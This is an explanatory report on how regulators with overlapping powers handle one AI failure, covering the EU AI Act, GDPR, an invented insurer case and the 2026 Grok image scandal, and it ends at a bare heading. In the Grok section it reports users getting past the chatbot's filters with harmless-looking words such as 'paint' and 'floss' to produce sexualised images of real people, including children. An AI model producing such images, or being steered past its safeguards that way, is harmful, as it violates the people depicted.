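# How regulators with overlapping powers can coordinate after a single AI failure

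## Why one AI failure can break several sets of rules

A regulator is a public body with legal power over some activity, such as selling insurance, making medical devices or handling personal data. It usually sets detailed rules under a law, receives reports when something goes wrong, investigates, orders companies to change what they do, and fines them. The authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, are a fairly complete example. Zhou (2025), in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, sorted their powers into investigative, corrective and advisory. They can find that a company broke the law, warn it, ban it from processing data and fine it. They also advise organisations and authorise particular uses of data.

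More than one regulator often has authority over the same artificial intelligence (AI) system. For example, a credit-scoring system that a bank buys from another company processes personal data and helps decide who gets a loan. If it fails, the bank and the seller may have broken privacy law, banking rules and AI-specific law at once. Regulators' powers overlap when two or more of them have legal power over the same AI failure.

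In the EU, the authorities involved are mostly of four kinds. A data protection authority, such as Ireland's Data Protection Commission, enforces privacy law. The UK's equivalent is the Information Commissioner's Office. A sector supervisor oversees one industry, such as banking, insurance or medical devices. A market surveillance authority is the national body that enforces the rules on AI systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises certain AI systems as well as general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products.

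### Why legislatures create several regulators

The simplest reason is that different laws protect different interests. Privacy law protects people's rights over information about them. Insurance rules are meant to ensure that insurers can pay claims and treat customers fairly, and medical device rules are meant to keep devices from hurting patients. Zhou describes the GDPR as a fundamental rights law and the AI Act as a product safety law. Protecting each interest takes different expertise, and a privacy lawyer is probably not the best person to judge whether a symptom checker gives sound advice about chest pain.

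Politics explains much of the rest. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012), the standard account, collects competing explanations for why the US Congress so often gives several agencies a share of one problem. One is that members of Congress want the agencies their own committees oversee to get part of any new power. Another is that several agencies are harder for an industry to capture than one, since lobbyists must work on all of them.

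Bargaining can also explain why agencies share power, as Freeman and Rossi illustrate with a model of car emissions policy. The President, the House and the Senate each want a different balance between protecting the environment and protecting established car makers. An environmental agency or a transport agency acting alone would choose a standard outside the range that all three accept. If the two agencies share power, their compromise may well fall inside that range. A law that gives power to both is then the only one that can pass, short of paying for a new agency.

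Some overlap is accidental, because laws are made one at a time. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency regulate greenhouse gases, so the agency's work on vehicle emissions came to overlap with another agency's fuel economy rules. Freeman and Rossi think the origin of an overlap matters later, because legislators may welcome coordination if the overlap was accidental but will probably resist it if the overlap lets them claim credit and pass on blame.

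The EU's overlap is at least partly deliberate, since the AI Act added rules and removed very few. Under Article 2, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), data protection law still applies to any personal data that an AI system uses, and other EU rules on consumer protection and product safety remain unchanged.

Merging the regulators would not eliminate the problem. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress folded more than forty agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, and Freeman and Rossi report that disputes over who handles drug trafficking continued inside and around the new department. Biber (2012), in a reply to their article, treats the choice between lumping decisions together and splitting them up as a permanent one. In later work on American banking regulators, *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in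 Banking Regulation*, Camacho and Glicksman (2019) treat the amount of overlap between agencies and the amount of coordination between them as separate design choices, which reformers tend to confuse. Two authorities can work closely together or not at all, whether or not their fields overlap.

### Four sources of overlap

Freeman and Rossi distinguish four ways a legislature can share power among agencies. It can give two agencies the same function, as in American competition law, which the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce. It can give agencies related roles divided by sector, product or territory, as when one American agency covers most food and another covers meat and poultry. It can give agencies different main missions but require them to cooperate on some task, as police and land managers do along the border. Or it can require every agency to agree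 before a project goes ahead, such as a company's power line across federal land.

That list sorts overlaps by the form of the legislature's decision. For an AI failure, it is more useful to adapt it to sort them by what brings in the second authority: two laws that protect the same interest, two laws that protect different interests, several companies in one supply chain, or several territories.

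Two laws can protect the same interest. For example, software that looks for cancer in tissue samples is both a medical device and an AI system, and both device law and the AI Act aim to keep unsafe products away from patients. This kind of overlap is the most likely to cause waste. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that makers of such software must already prove its clinical validity and monitor its safety for as long as it is in use, so a separate AI assessment would duplicate the work without "adding a single meaningful patient safety check". MedTech Europe represents companies that would bear the cost, and it offers examples rather than measurements, but the EU has accepted part of its argument. The amended AI Act requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 which duties may be limited because a product law already gives equal or better protection, provided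 that the overall level of protection does not drop.

Rules can't be trimmed in this way when the laws protect different interests, because neither law can replace the other. Tielemans, in *Sanctions under EU GDPR and recent data regulations*, gives the example of a very large online platform that combines personal data from several of its services. This can break both the GDPR, which protects personal data, and the Digital Markets Act, which protects competition. Each law has its own enforcement rules and competent authority, so the company may face two investigations and two fines for one act.

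Supply chains bring in further authorities because the law gives different duties to different companies. Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a bank or a hospital. The GDPR separately distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The law firm Taylor Wessing advises companies to map one set of roles onto the other, which is sensible because the two may not match. A supply chain can also involve more than two companies. Suppose a hospital uses a triage system from a vendor that built it on another company's general-purpose model. The AI Office supervises the model's maker, a market surveillance authority supervises the vendor's system, and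 a health supervisor oversees the hospital. If patients are harmed, each of the three companies has a reason to blame the other two.

Authorities in different countries can disagree even when they enforce the same law on the same facts. Shortly before the GDPR took effect in 2018, Meta rewrote the terms of service for Facebook and Instagram and argued that this contract allowed it to use people's data for targeted advertising. Zhou says the Irish authority, which oversees Meta because the company has a base there, accepted the argument in a draft decision. Other European authorities objected strongly. The European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, overruled the Irish position, and Ireland then fined Meta €390 million. No comparable board can overrule authorities on different continents. This mattered in practice in 2026, when sexualised images from the chatbot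 Grok drew in regulators from several continents.

### Gaps

The opposite problem is a regulatory gap, a harm or activity over which no authority has power. A country with many regulators can still have gaps, as the United States did in finance before the 2008 crisis. Five federal agencies divided the field by sector, and Freeman and Rossi note that critics called the arrangement both duplicative and inadequate. Some firms answered to several agencies while nonbanks doing similar business answered to none, and no agency dealt with the risks of the new financial conglomerates. Overlap can also produce something close to a gap if each authority leaves a case to the other.

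A dispute over medical AI in 2026 shows how hard it can be to remove an overlap without opening a gap. The AI Act sorts product laws into two lists. The Act's duties for "high-risk" AI apply directly to products on the first list, which includes medical devices. Only a few of its articles apply to products on the second list, and the substantive requirements have to come from the product law itself. Members of the European Parliament proposed to move medical devices from the first list to the second. The campaign group Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that AI devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the meaningful duties that go with it. MedTech Europe answered that the same controls would continue inside device law, in a more coherent form.

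The main question is whether device law would really take over equivalent duties. Health Action International expected that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would not close the gap, while the industry thought a second set of checks added nothing. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted both laws to apply in parallel, and MedTech Europe reports that the Council's position prevailed. Medical devices are still on the first list in the amended Act. The argument has moved to the revision of device law. A Commission proposal of December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework (Taylor Wessing, 2026). Parliament's public health committee has backed a version that largely keeps that proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

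### The insurer example

The insurer example, an invented case, combines these points. It is set in 2029 because the EU has postponed many of the relevant duties, and all of them will be in force by then. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment postponing them came into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including health insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

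A health insurer with a yearly turnover of €2 billion uses an AI system bought from a vendor with a turnover of €1 billion. The insurer is the deployer and the vendor is the provider. The system calculates what each customer pays and includes a symptom checker, which counts as a medical device. After the vendor releases an update, the system overcharges people who have one particular illness, gives some of them unsafe medical advice, and exposes their health records.

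| What went wrong | Laws it touches |
|---|---|
| Overcharging people with one illness | AI Act, GDPR, insurance and consumer rules on fair treatment |
| Unsafe medical advice | Medical device law, AI Act |
| Exposed health records | GDPR, rules on the security of insurers' computer systems, possibly the AI Act |

The overcharging falls under the AI Act because the Act lists pricing health insurance for individuals as a high-risk use. It also falls under the GDPR, which gives health data special protection and gives people rights against important decisions that a machine makes alone. Whether those rights apply depends on how much the insurer's staff were involved in setting the prices.

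For the unsafe advice, the main reference is the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of official answers on how device law and the AI Act apply together. A guide to it, OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), explains that most AI devices that need approval from an independent testing body are also high-risk AI systems, so the manufacturer must meet both sets of requirements. The symptom checker in the example is one of these devices. The pending revision of device law could change this before 2029.

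The exposed records are mostly a privacy matter, but a leak that the AI system itself caused may be an incident under the AI Act as well as data protection law. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, and data protection is such a right.

Because a single update caused all of this, the data protection authority, the insurance supervisor, the device authority and the market surveillance authority would each want to know what the vendor changed, how it tested the change, and when either company noticed the problem. They could run parallel investigations, looking into the same events separately, with or without contact between them. They could also run a joint investigation, in which several authorities share evidence and usually publish one report. Or a lead authority could handle the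 case on behalf of the others, which would keep a right to be heard or to object.

Fines raise the same problem of division. When several authorities fine one company for the same facts, the cumulative penalty may be far more than any one of them would have thought right. European law has a principle, *ne bis in idem*, against trying or punishing someone twice for the same facts. Tielemans points out that courts have often allowed double proceedings anyway when the laws behind them serve distinct and complementary aims.

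How having several authorities affects a company's behaviour is less obvious. Freeman and Rossi list insurance against one agency's failure as a benefit of shared authority, and imagine a coast guard inspection that finds safety problems on an oil rig after the offshore regulator has missed them. A company that expects a second inspection has more reason to fix its rig, or its AI model. They also list duplicate and inconsistent rules as drawbacks, and a developer who faces those may put its effort into paperwork and lawyers instead, and tell every authority as little as possible. The question is therefore both how the authorities should divide the work on a failure like the insurer's, and whether having several of them makes developers more careful or only more defensive.

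## The Grok image scandal of 2026

The Grok scandal is a real case similar to the hypothetical insurer example. A company changed an AI product in December 2025, and within two months privacy regulators, online safety regulators, a consumer agency and prosecutors were all involved. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, one of Elon Musk's companies. People can also use it on X (formerly Twitter), which belongs to the same corporate group.

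The fullest public account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports on an investigation that ended in June. It describes three ways of using Grok, and the differences between them greatly affected who could investigate what. X Corp. provides "Grok on X", a chatbot inside the platform. xAI runs the @Grok account, which replies to anyone who tags it in a thread on X, and everyone who can see the thread can see the reply. xAI also owns the standalone Grok app and website, where what a user makes stays private unless the user shares it.

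### From the edit button to the first restrictions

X users could generate images with Grok starting in August 2024. In spring 2025 the @Grok account began to generate images too, and about a month later it began to edit existing ones. In July 2025 xAI introduced a new model, Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face recognisable in an edited picture. On 23 and 24 December 2025, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. The button took users to the standalone Grok website, where they could edit the picture and then download the result or post it on X.

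In the days that followed, people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people, including children. The companies blame "adversarial users" who got past the filters with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". The companies say they began investigating on 28 December. The @Grok account apologised that day for an image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16 years old.

xAI introduced its first technical restrictions eleven days later, on 8 January 2026. It blocked requests to the @Grok account for such images and limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers. It extended the block to the other two versions on 14 January.

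Nobody has established how many sexualised images Grok made. According to news reports cited by the Canadian commissioner, Grok was producing more than 6,000 sexualised deepfakes an hour by 8 January and had made 1.8 million sexualised images since 29 December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated about 3 million for the same eleven days. *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X* (Jahangir, 2026) says more than 23,000 of those "appeared to depict children". Another non-profit, AI Forensics, analysed over 20,000 images Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger.

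These figures probably do not all measure the same thing, since researchers may disagree about whether a picture of an adult in a bikini is "sexualised" and about how old a person looks. The commissioner took no position on the number and concluded only that such images were present, which the companies did not deny. The companies' own figures were of little help in estimating the total. X Corp. said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, and xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a count for its standalone app.

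### Who investigated

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal case a week later. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) concerns the company that provides X in the UK. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to take such content down quickly. Canada's Privacy Commissioner followed on 15 January with complaints against both X Corp. and xAI.

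The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists two main issues: whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before doing so. The DSA allows the Commission to fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

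Two more privacy regulators took action in February. The ICO (2026), the UK's data protection authority, announced formal investigations into XIUC and xAI on 3 February. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) (DPC), the lead authority for X under the GDPR, announced an inquiry into XIUC on 17 February. GRC Report's *Ireland Steps Into Expanding European Probe of Grok & AI-Generated Harm* lists the GDPR articles at issue, which cover the basic principles of data processing, its legal basis, privacy by design and impact assessments. GDPR fines can reach 4% of global turnover, according to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes*. The same article reports that French criminal investigators raided X's Paris offices. *X marks the spot*, a note by the law firm Macfarlanes, mentions a further investigation by the California Department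 of Justice.

Jahangir describes a joint statement in which Brazil's consumer agency, data protection authority and federal prosecutors gave xAI 30 days to stop Grok from producing fake sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. India's technology ministry warned X that it could lose its legal protection. X responded by blocking over 3,500 pieces of content and deleting more than 600 accounts, but Indian officials reportedly still thought this inadequate. Australia's eSafety Commissioner asked X for information without opening a formal case.

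The table gives the latest month for which each status is confirmed. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Authority | Law | Company | Opened | Status | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Online Safety Act | XIUC | 12 January 2026 | Open, narrowed in October (December 2026) | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater; a court can block the site |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Federal private-sector privacy law (PIPEDA) | X Corp. and xAI | 15 January 2026 | Violations found, not resolved (June 2026) | No power to fine or issue orders |
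| European Commission | DSA | X | 26 January 2026 | Open (December 2026) | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| ICO (UK) | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act | XIUC and xAI | 3 February 2026 | Open (February 2026) | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| DPC (Ireland) | GDPR | XIUC | Announced 17 February 2026 | Open (February 2026) | 4% of worldwide turnover |
| California Department of Justice | State law | – | By February 2026 | Open (February 2026) | – |
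| French prosecutors | Criminal law | X | By February 2026 | Open (March 2026) | – |
| Brazil's consumer agency, data protection authority and prosecutors | Consumer and data protection law | xAI | January 2026 | 30-day deadline set (January 2026) | – |
| Indonesia's digital ministry | Rules for electronic system providers | X | January 2026 | Blocked, in talks with X (January 2026) | Blocking |
| Malaysia's communications regulator | – | X | January 2026 | Block lifted (January 2026) | Blocking |

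### The chatbot gap in the UK

Ofcom could investigate X but not the making of illegal images in xAI's own app. The Online Safety Act regulates search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users share content with each other. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. When the Act does cover a chatbot, it generally regulates the images the chatbot makes only if they are pornographic, users can share them with each other on the service, or the chatbot searches the internet to make them.

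X had duties over a picture that @Grok posted in a thread, because other users could see it. xAI had no equivalent duty over an identical picture that someone made alone in the standalone app. The only rule that seemed to apply to the app requires services that publish pornography to check their users' ages, and Ofcom said it was considering whether to investigate xAI under it. Such a case might have kept children from using the app to view pornography, but it would not have helped a woman whose colleague used the app to undress her in a photo.

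The edit button makes the distinction look rather arbitrary. Pressing it on X took the user to xAI's website, where the editing happened, and the edited picture fell within Ofcom's powers only if the user posted it on X. Most of the public harm fell outside this gap, though. According to the Canadian report, the problem occurred primarily on X, through the @Grok account.

Data protection law has no such boundary, because a photo of a recognisable person is personal data wherever it is edited. The ICO could therefore open cases against both companies and examine how xAI developed Grok as well as how people used it. But the ICO is investigating whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built in proper safeguards, which isn't quite the same as whether they prevented illegal images. Sexual images of children who do not exist would probably fall outside its case, because they contain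 nobody's personal data.

The UK government responded first with criminal law. From 6 February it became an offence to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent. Wiggin's *Grok controversy* notes that the government also made this a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, so platforms must take proportionate steps to stop users from encountering such images. This strengthened X's duties but did not bring private chatbot conversations under the Act. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned tech companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes on their platforms. That warning did not extend the Act to private chatbot conversations either. Ofcom said that any wider powers were for government and Parliament to decide, and Macfarlanes described Westminster as already moving to close loopholes.

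### Canada's findings

Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, published his findings on 11 June, just under five months after he opened the case. He found that the companies did not have valid consent from the people in the images, and that a reasonable person would not find it appropriate to use personal information for an image service that could produce sexualised deepfakes.

Dufresne decided that a deepfake counts as personal information, and so is subject to consent rules, because it appears to be about a specific person even when what it shows never happened. He also decided that X and xAI needed express consent, because the material is sensitive, people who post a holiday photo do not expect anyone to turn it into pornography, and victims can lose their jobs or be exposed to blackmail. The companies had no process for obtaining consent.

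The companies answered that they did not need one, since "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. On this view, whoever types the prompt collects and uses the information, for personal or artistic purposes that the privacy law exempts. Dufresne rejected the argument because X and xAI had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business, and their own privacy policies described the user content that they collect. He seems right. A user may well be committing a crime, but that does not settle what the company owed to the person in the photo. If the defence had succeeded, responsibility would have passed from two companies to a very large number of individuals, most of whom no privacy regulator could pursue. Dufresne told Bryant, in *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, that criminal law should deal with some of these users, but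 that it applies only after the harm is done.

The most revealing evidence in the report is probably the companies' privacy impact assessments, which set out a product's risks to people's privacy. X Corp. had written one for Aurora, an older image model, but did not update it for Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account, because it considered the account just another way to reach existing functions. Dufresne disagreed because @Grok shows its pictures to everyone in the thread. xAI had foreseen that people might use Grok for sexual exploitation, but it relied on its safeguards and on limits for users who had not logged in, and rated even the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk.

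Dufresne recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that their safeguards worked. They refused, but agreed to yearly independent audits, regular monitoring and a formal process for anticipating privacy problems, and promised quarterly reports with evidence. X Corp. said its measures had roughly halved the "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", but Dufresne points out that it is unclear what total was halved. The report therefore classes the complaint as well-founded and unresolved.

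When the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) announced the findings, he said the current law gives him no power to issue orders and repeated his request for the power to fine. Bryant quotes him as saying of the suspension, "I can't force them to do it." He can still take the companies to the Federal Court, a process he described as lengthy and expensive.

### The cases that remain open

The authorities that can impose large fines have been slower. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom must issue a provisional notice with its evidence and consider the company's reply before it decides. On 14 October 2026, nine months into the case, it narrowed the investigation without having issued a notice.

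Ofcom had found that users who had not verified their age could, in some circumstances, see age-gated pornography on X. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then stopped investigating whether X had met its duties to protect children from harmful content, and made no findings on them. It continued to investigate X's duties on illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Narrowing the investigation looks sensible because it leaves the central part of the case intact. By Ofcom's account, the age-gate fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the investigation. The case was still open at the beginning of December, and Ofcom had said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

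The Commission has not decided its Grok case either. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches, including the misleading design of X's blue checkmarks. X is challenging that fine in the EU's General Court, and *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support the challenge. The department accuses the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction. A fine over Grok would probably meet the same opposition.

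The ICO's case has no known outcome, and the office has said it will not comment while it investigates. French prosecutors seem to be looking at motive, which none of the regulators has made part of its case. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a March report in *Le Monde* that the prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

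### What the investigations achieved

Most of the visible improvement came before the main investigations had properly begun. Ofcom and the ICO had both contacted the companies by 7 January, and xAI introduced its first restrictions on 8 January, four days before Ofcom opened its formal case. AI Forensics found that the share of sampled images with people in minimal clothing had dropped from over half to nearly 10% by 13–14 January. At that point, the ICO and the Canadian, EU and Irish regulators had not yet opened their cases.

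It is hard to say how much of this the regulators caused, because the companies were also facing terrible publicity. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X* says that X first restricted the tool to paying subscribers, then changed course under pressure from European regulators. Malaysia got a fast result from its block, which it lifted within weeks, after X added safety measures. But blocking also stops lawful use, and Ofcom has warned that it is hard to justify under British law because it affects freedom of expression.

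The later investigations have added less so far. Canada's produced a public record of what the companies had and had not assessed, along with promises of audits. Ofcom's led X to repair its age gates. Only Canada's is known to have reached findings. It was also the only one that could not end in a fine, which may partly explain why it finished first, since a company has less to contest when it faces no penalty.

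The investigations overlapped a good deal. The Canadian, British and Irish privacy authorities all examined whether the companies could lawfully use people's photos in this way and whether they had built in safeguards. The ICO and the DPC apply very similar laws, and both are investigating XIUC. Ofcom and the Commission are both examining whether X assessed the risks before it changed its service. All five presumably need the same evidence, such as the risk assessments, the design of the filters, and a record of what staff knew in late December. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) had already opened an inquiry in April 2025 into the use of public posts on X to train Grok.

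Some of this repetition is unavoidable, because a finding under Canadian privacy law does not establish a breach of British online safety law. But each authority could have avoided collecting all the facts again. The UK regulators Ofcom and the ICO did coordinate to some extent, publishing their statements on the same day and saying they were working closely together.

Regulators had less to build on internationally. The Global Online Safety Regulators Network brings together authorities such as Ofcom, Australia's eSafety Commissioner and Ireland's media regulator, which chaired it in January 2026. Jahangir describes it as a forum for coordination with no enforcement role. Its members work under different laws, and an Ofcom spokesperson acknowledged that national rules limit what they can share. When Jahangir asked regulators how they were cooperating over Grok, they gave no details. In January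 the network published a position paper on age checks, which also warned companies against "regulatory forum shopping". Age checks are of limited relevance here, because they would not stop an adult from using Grok to undress a photo of a child. South Korea's communications regulator had earlier suggested that the network could one day lead joint investigations, if its members had the legal authority and wanted to.

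Even with so many authorities involved, parts of the failure received little attention. The Commission's and the DPC's cases, as announced, cover Grok's functions on X but not xAI's standalone app. That left the EU with roughly the same gap as the UK, although the GDPR would have allowed a wider inquiry. The missing count also means that regulators can't check X's claim to have halved the violations, and it makes it harder for the Commission to assess the gravity of any breach, which it must consider when setting a DSA fine.

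### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU has since banned some nudification tools, or nudifiers, which are AI systems that turn an ordinary photo of a person into a nude or sexual one. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act, prohibits AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

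A company may not sell or supply a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. The ban also applies to a general system if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical changes, and if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making the material.

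This text is simple to apply to a clothes-removal app but would be harder to apply to Grok. If the ban had applied in December 2025, xAI would have pointed to its filters, and a regulator would have replied that users got around them with everyday words and that the first technical restrictions took eleven days. The regulator would probably have had the better argument, but the word "adequate" leaves much open to dispute. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the amendment through Parliament, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. That is accurate for the apps, but for general chatbots the law works more like a safety standard. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

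National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that on the ban's first day, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of these apps. Using both laws makes sense because the apps' makers may be harder to find than the companies through which people find the apps.

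Vergnolle doubts that new provisions were the best place to start. The DSA already required X to assess the risks of its service every year. She found that X had published three reports on these assessments and that none covered Grok. She argues that the law requires X to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". In her view, the Commission should first make clear that platforms are not free to leave integrated services out of their reports.

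The argument is strong for X itself, because the duty already existed, the Commission had the power to enforce it, and IT-Online reports that the Commission had sent X questions about Grok on 19 September, three months before the edit button appeared. The argument is weaker for other companies, because the DSA requires risk assessments only from very large platforms. Stricter enforcement would not have reached a small nudifier site, and might not have reached xAI's standalone app. The ban closes that gap, but it also exposes companies like X to another set of authorities and another possible fine.

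The ban will need enforcing too. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most seemed to rely on users ticking a box to confirm they had consent. In a test of ten sites with a realistic photo, none refused the photo because of its content, eight began undressing the subject without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

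A first-day check is weak evidence of how well the ban will work in a year. Mantzarlis also used an AI-generated face to avoid undressing a real person, but the new law protects only identifiable people, so a site that undresses an invented person has not strictly broken it. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how these sites process photos or a legal safe harbour for tests with real photos that people have donated for the purpose.

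## Which authority has power over which part of the failure

At least one body in each of the EU's 27 member states enforces the AI Act, alongside the AI Office in Brussels. Data protection, financial and medical device authorities also keep the powers that other laws give them. An insurer or hospital whose AI system fails therefore needs to know who enforces the AI Act against it and which other authorities can act.

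### The national authorities

A market surveillance authority can demand a company's technical documents and training data, order the company to fix an AI system, and take the system off the market. If the authority can't determine from documents and tests whether the system complies, it can also ask for the source code.

Legislators gave much of this work to bodies that already know the field. The authority that already polices a product, such as a medical device or lift, also oversees the AI in it by default. Under Article 74(6), a bank or insurer's financial supervisor oversees high-risk AI that the firm sells or uses in direct connection with its financial services. Data protection authorities usually oversee AI that police and border agencies use. A member state can pick a different body for products or finance if it ensures that the authorities involved coordinate, so the responsible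 authority may differ between countries.

One authority can therefore sometimes enforce two laws. In the insurer example, the insurance supervisor would probably enforce both insurance law and the AI Act against the pricing system, and the device authority would likewise enforce both device law and the AI Act against the symptom checker. The separate market surveillance authority might then have no role, and both companies would deal with one fewer set of inspectors. But the insurance supervisor would still have to establish a breach of each law separately, and its staff may know much less about machine learning than about solvency.

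Some countries have been slow to set up these authorities. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 cites this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

Article 77 of the AI Act gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, which deal with discrimination, access to documents that companies and authorities produce under the Act. These bodies do not enforce the Act. The original article let them request documentation on a list of sensitive uses, and they only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Under the amended version, they must make requests through that authority, which has to provide the material without undue delay and obtain it from the company if necessary.

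The amendment helps these bodies in some ways, because the right now extends beyond the listed uses and both sides must assist each other. But it also puts another authority between them and the company. An equality body that suspects an insurer of overcharging people with diabetes may have to convince the insurance supervisor that it needs the pricing records. The amendment's preamble confirms that the equality body can still question the insurer directly if national law allows it.

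### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, usually called the AI omnibus, transferred authority over two groups of AI systems from the national authorities to the AI Office. Only the AI Office can now enforce the AI Act against the providers of those systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to 2 August 2026.

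One category covers AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, such as a model developer's own chatbot. The original Act already gave the AI Office powers where a single company made both the model and the system. The omnibus made those powers exclusive and extended them to corporate groups. The other category covers AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one that the Commission has designated under the DSA for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

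Grok would fall into both groups because it is part of X and is also a chatbot built on xAI's own model. The AI Office can therefore also supervise the standalone Grok app, which the Commission's DSA case, as announced, did not cover.

Centralising these cases makes sense. The Commission already supervises general-purpose models and the largest platforms, and a national authority investigating a chatbot would often need to understand a model that only the AI Office can inspect.

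There are exceptions for model developers' own systems, mostly where a specialised authority already exists. National authorities keep:

- AI related to products in Annex I, the Act's list of product laws, which covers medical devices, machinery and cars
- AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- AI that financial institutions provide, where Article 74(6) applies to it
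- AI that police forces and border agencies provide
- AI used in the administration of justice

The finance exception covers only AI that financial institutions provide, such as a credit-scoring system that a bank built on its own model. It does not cover a similar system that a technology company sells to the bank, because the company is not a financial institution. If the company also made the underlying model, the AI Office would supervise the company, and the bank's financial supervisor would supervise the bank.

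The exceptions also do not apply to very large platforms. On a literal reading, if a search engine built a symptom checker into its results, the AI Office would enforce the AI Act against it even though the checker was a medical device. The device authority would still enforce device law.

The AI Office has exclusive competence over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. When a hospital uses a model developer's chatbot, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the hospital. If the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the AI Office can examine how the developer tested it and the national authority can examine how the hospital's staff used it, but neither can enforce the AI Act against both the developer and the hospital.

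A national authority that suspects a breach in one of the AI Office's cases can send the Office a reasoned request to investigate. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines. That may be adequate for a complicated complaint, but it would be slow in an emergency. In the Grok scandal, xAI's second round of restrictions came only three weeks after the edit button arrived. The AI Office could act sooner, since it does not have to wait for a request.

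The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority and some more detailed powers of its own. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve data. It can also accept a company's commitments and make them legally binding. Before it restricts or recalls a system, it must notify the national authorities in the affected markets. The omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the number of investigators depends on the yearly budget.

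### Powers that arrived before the duties

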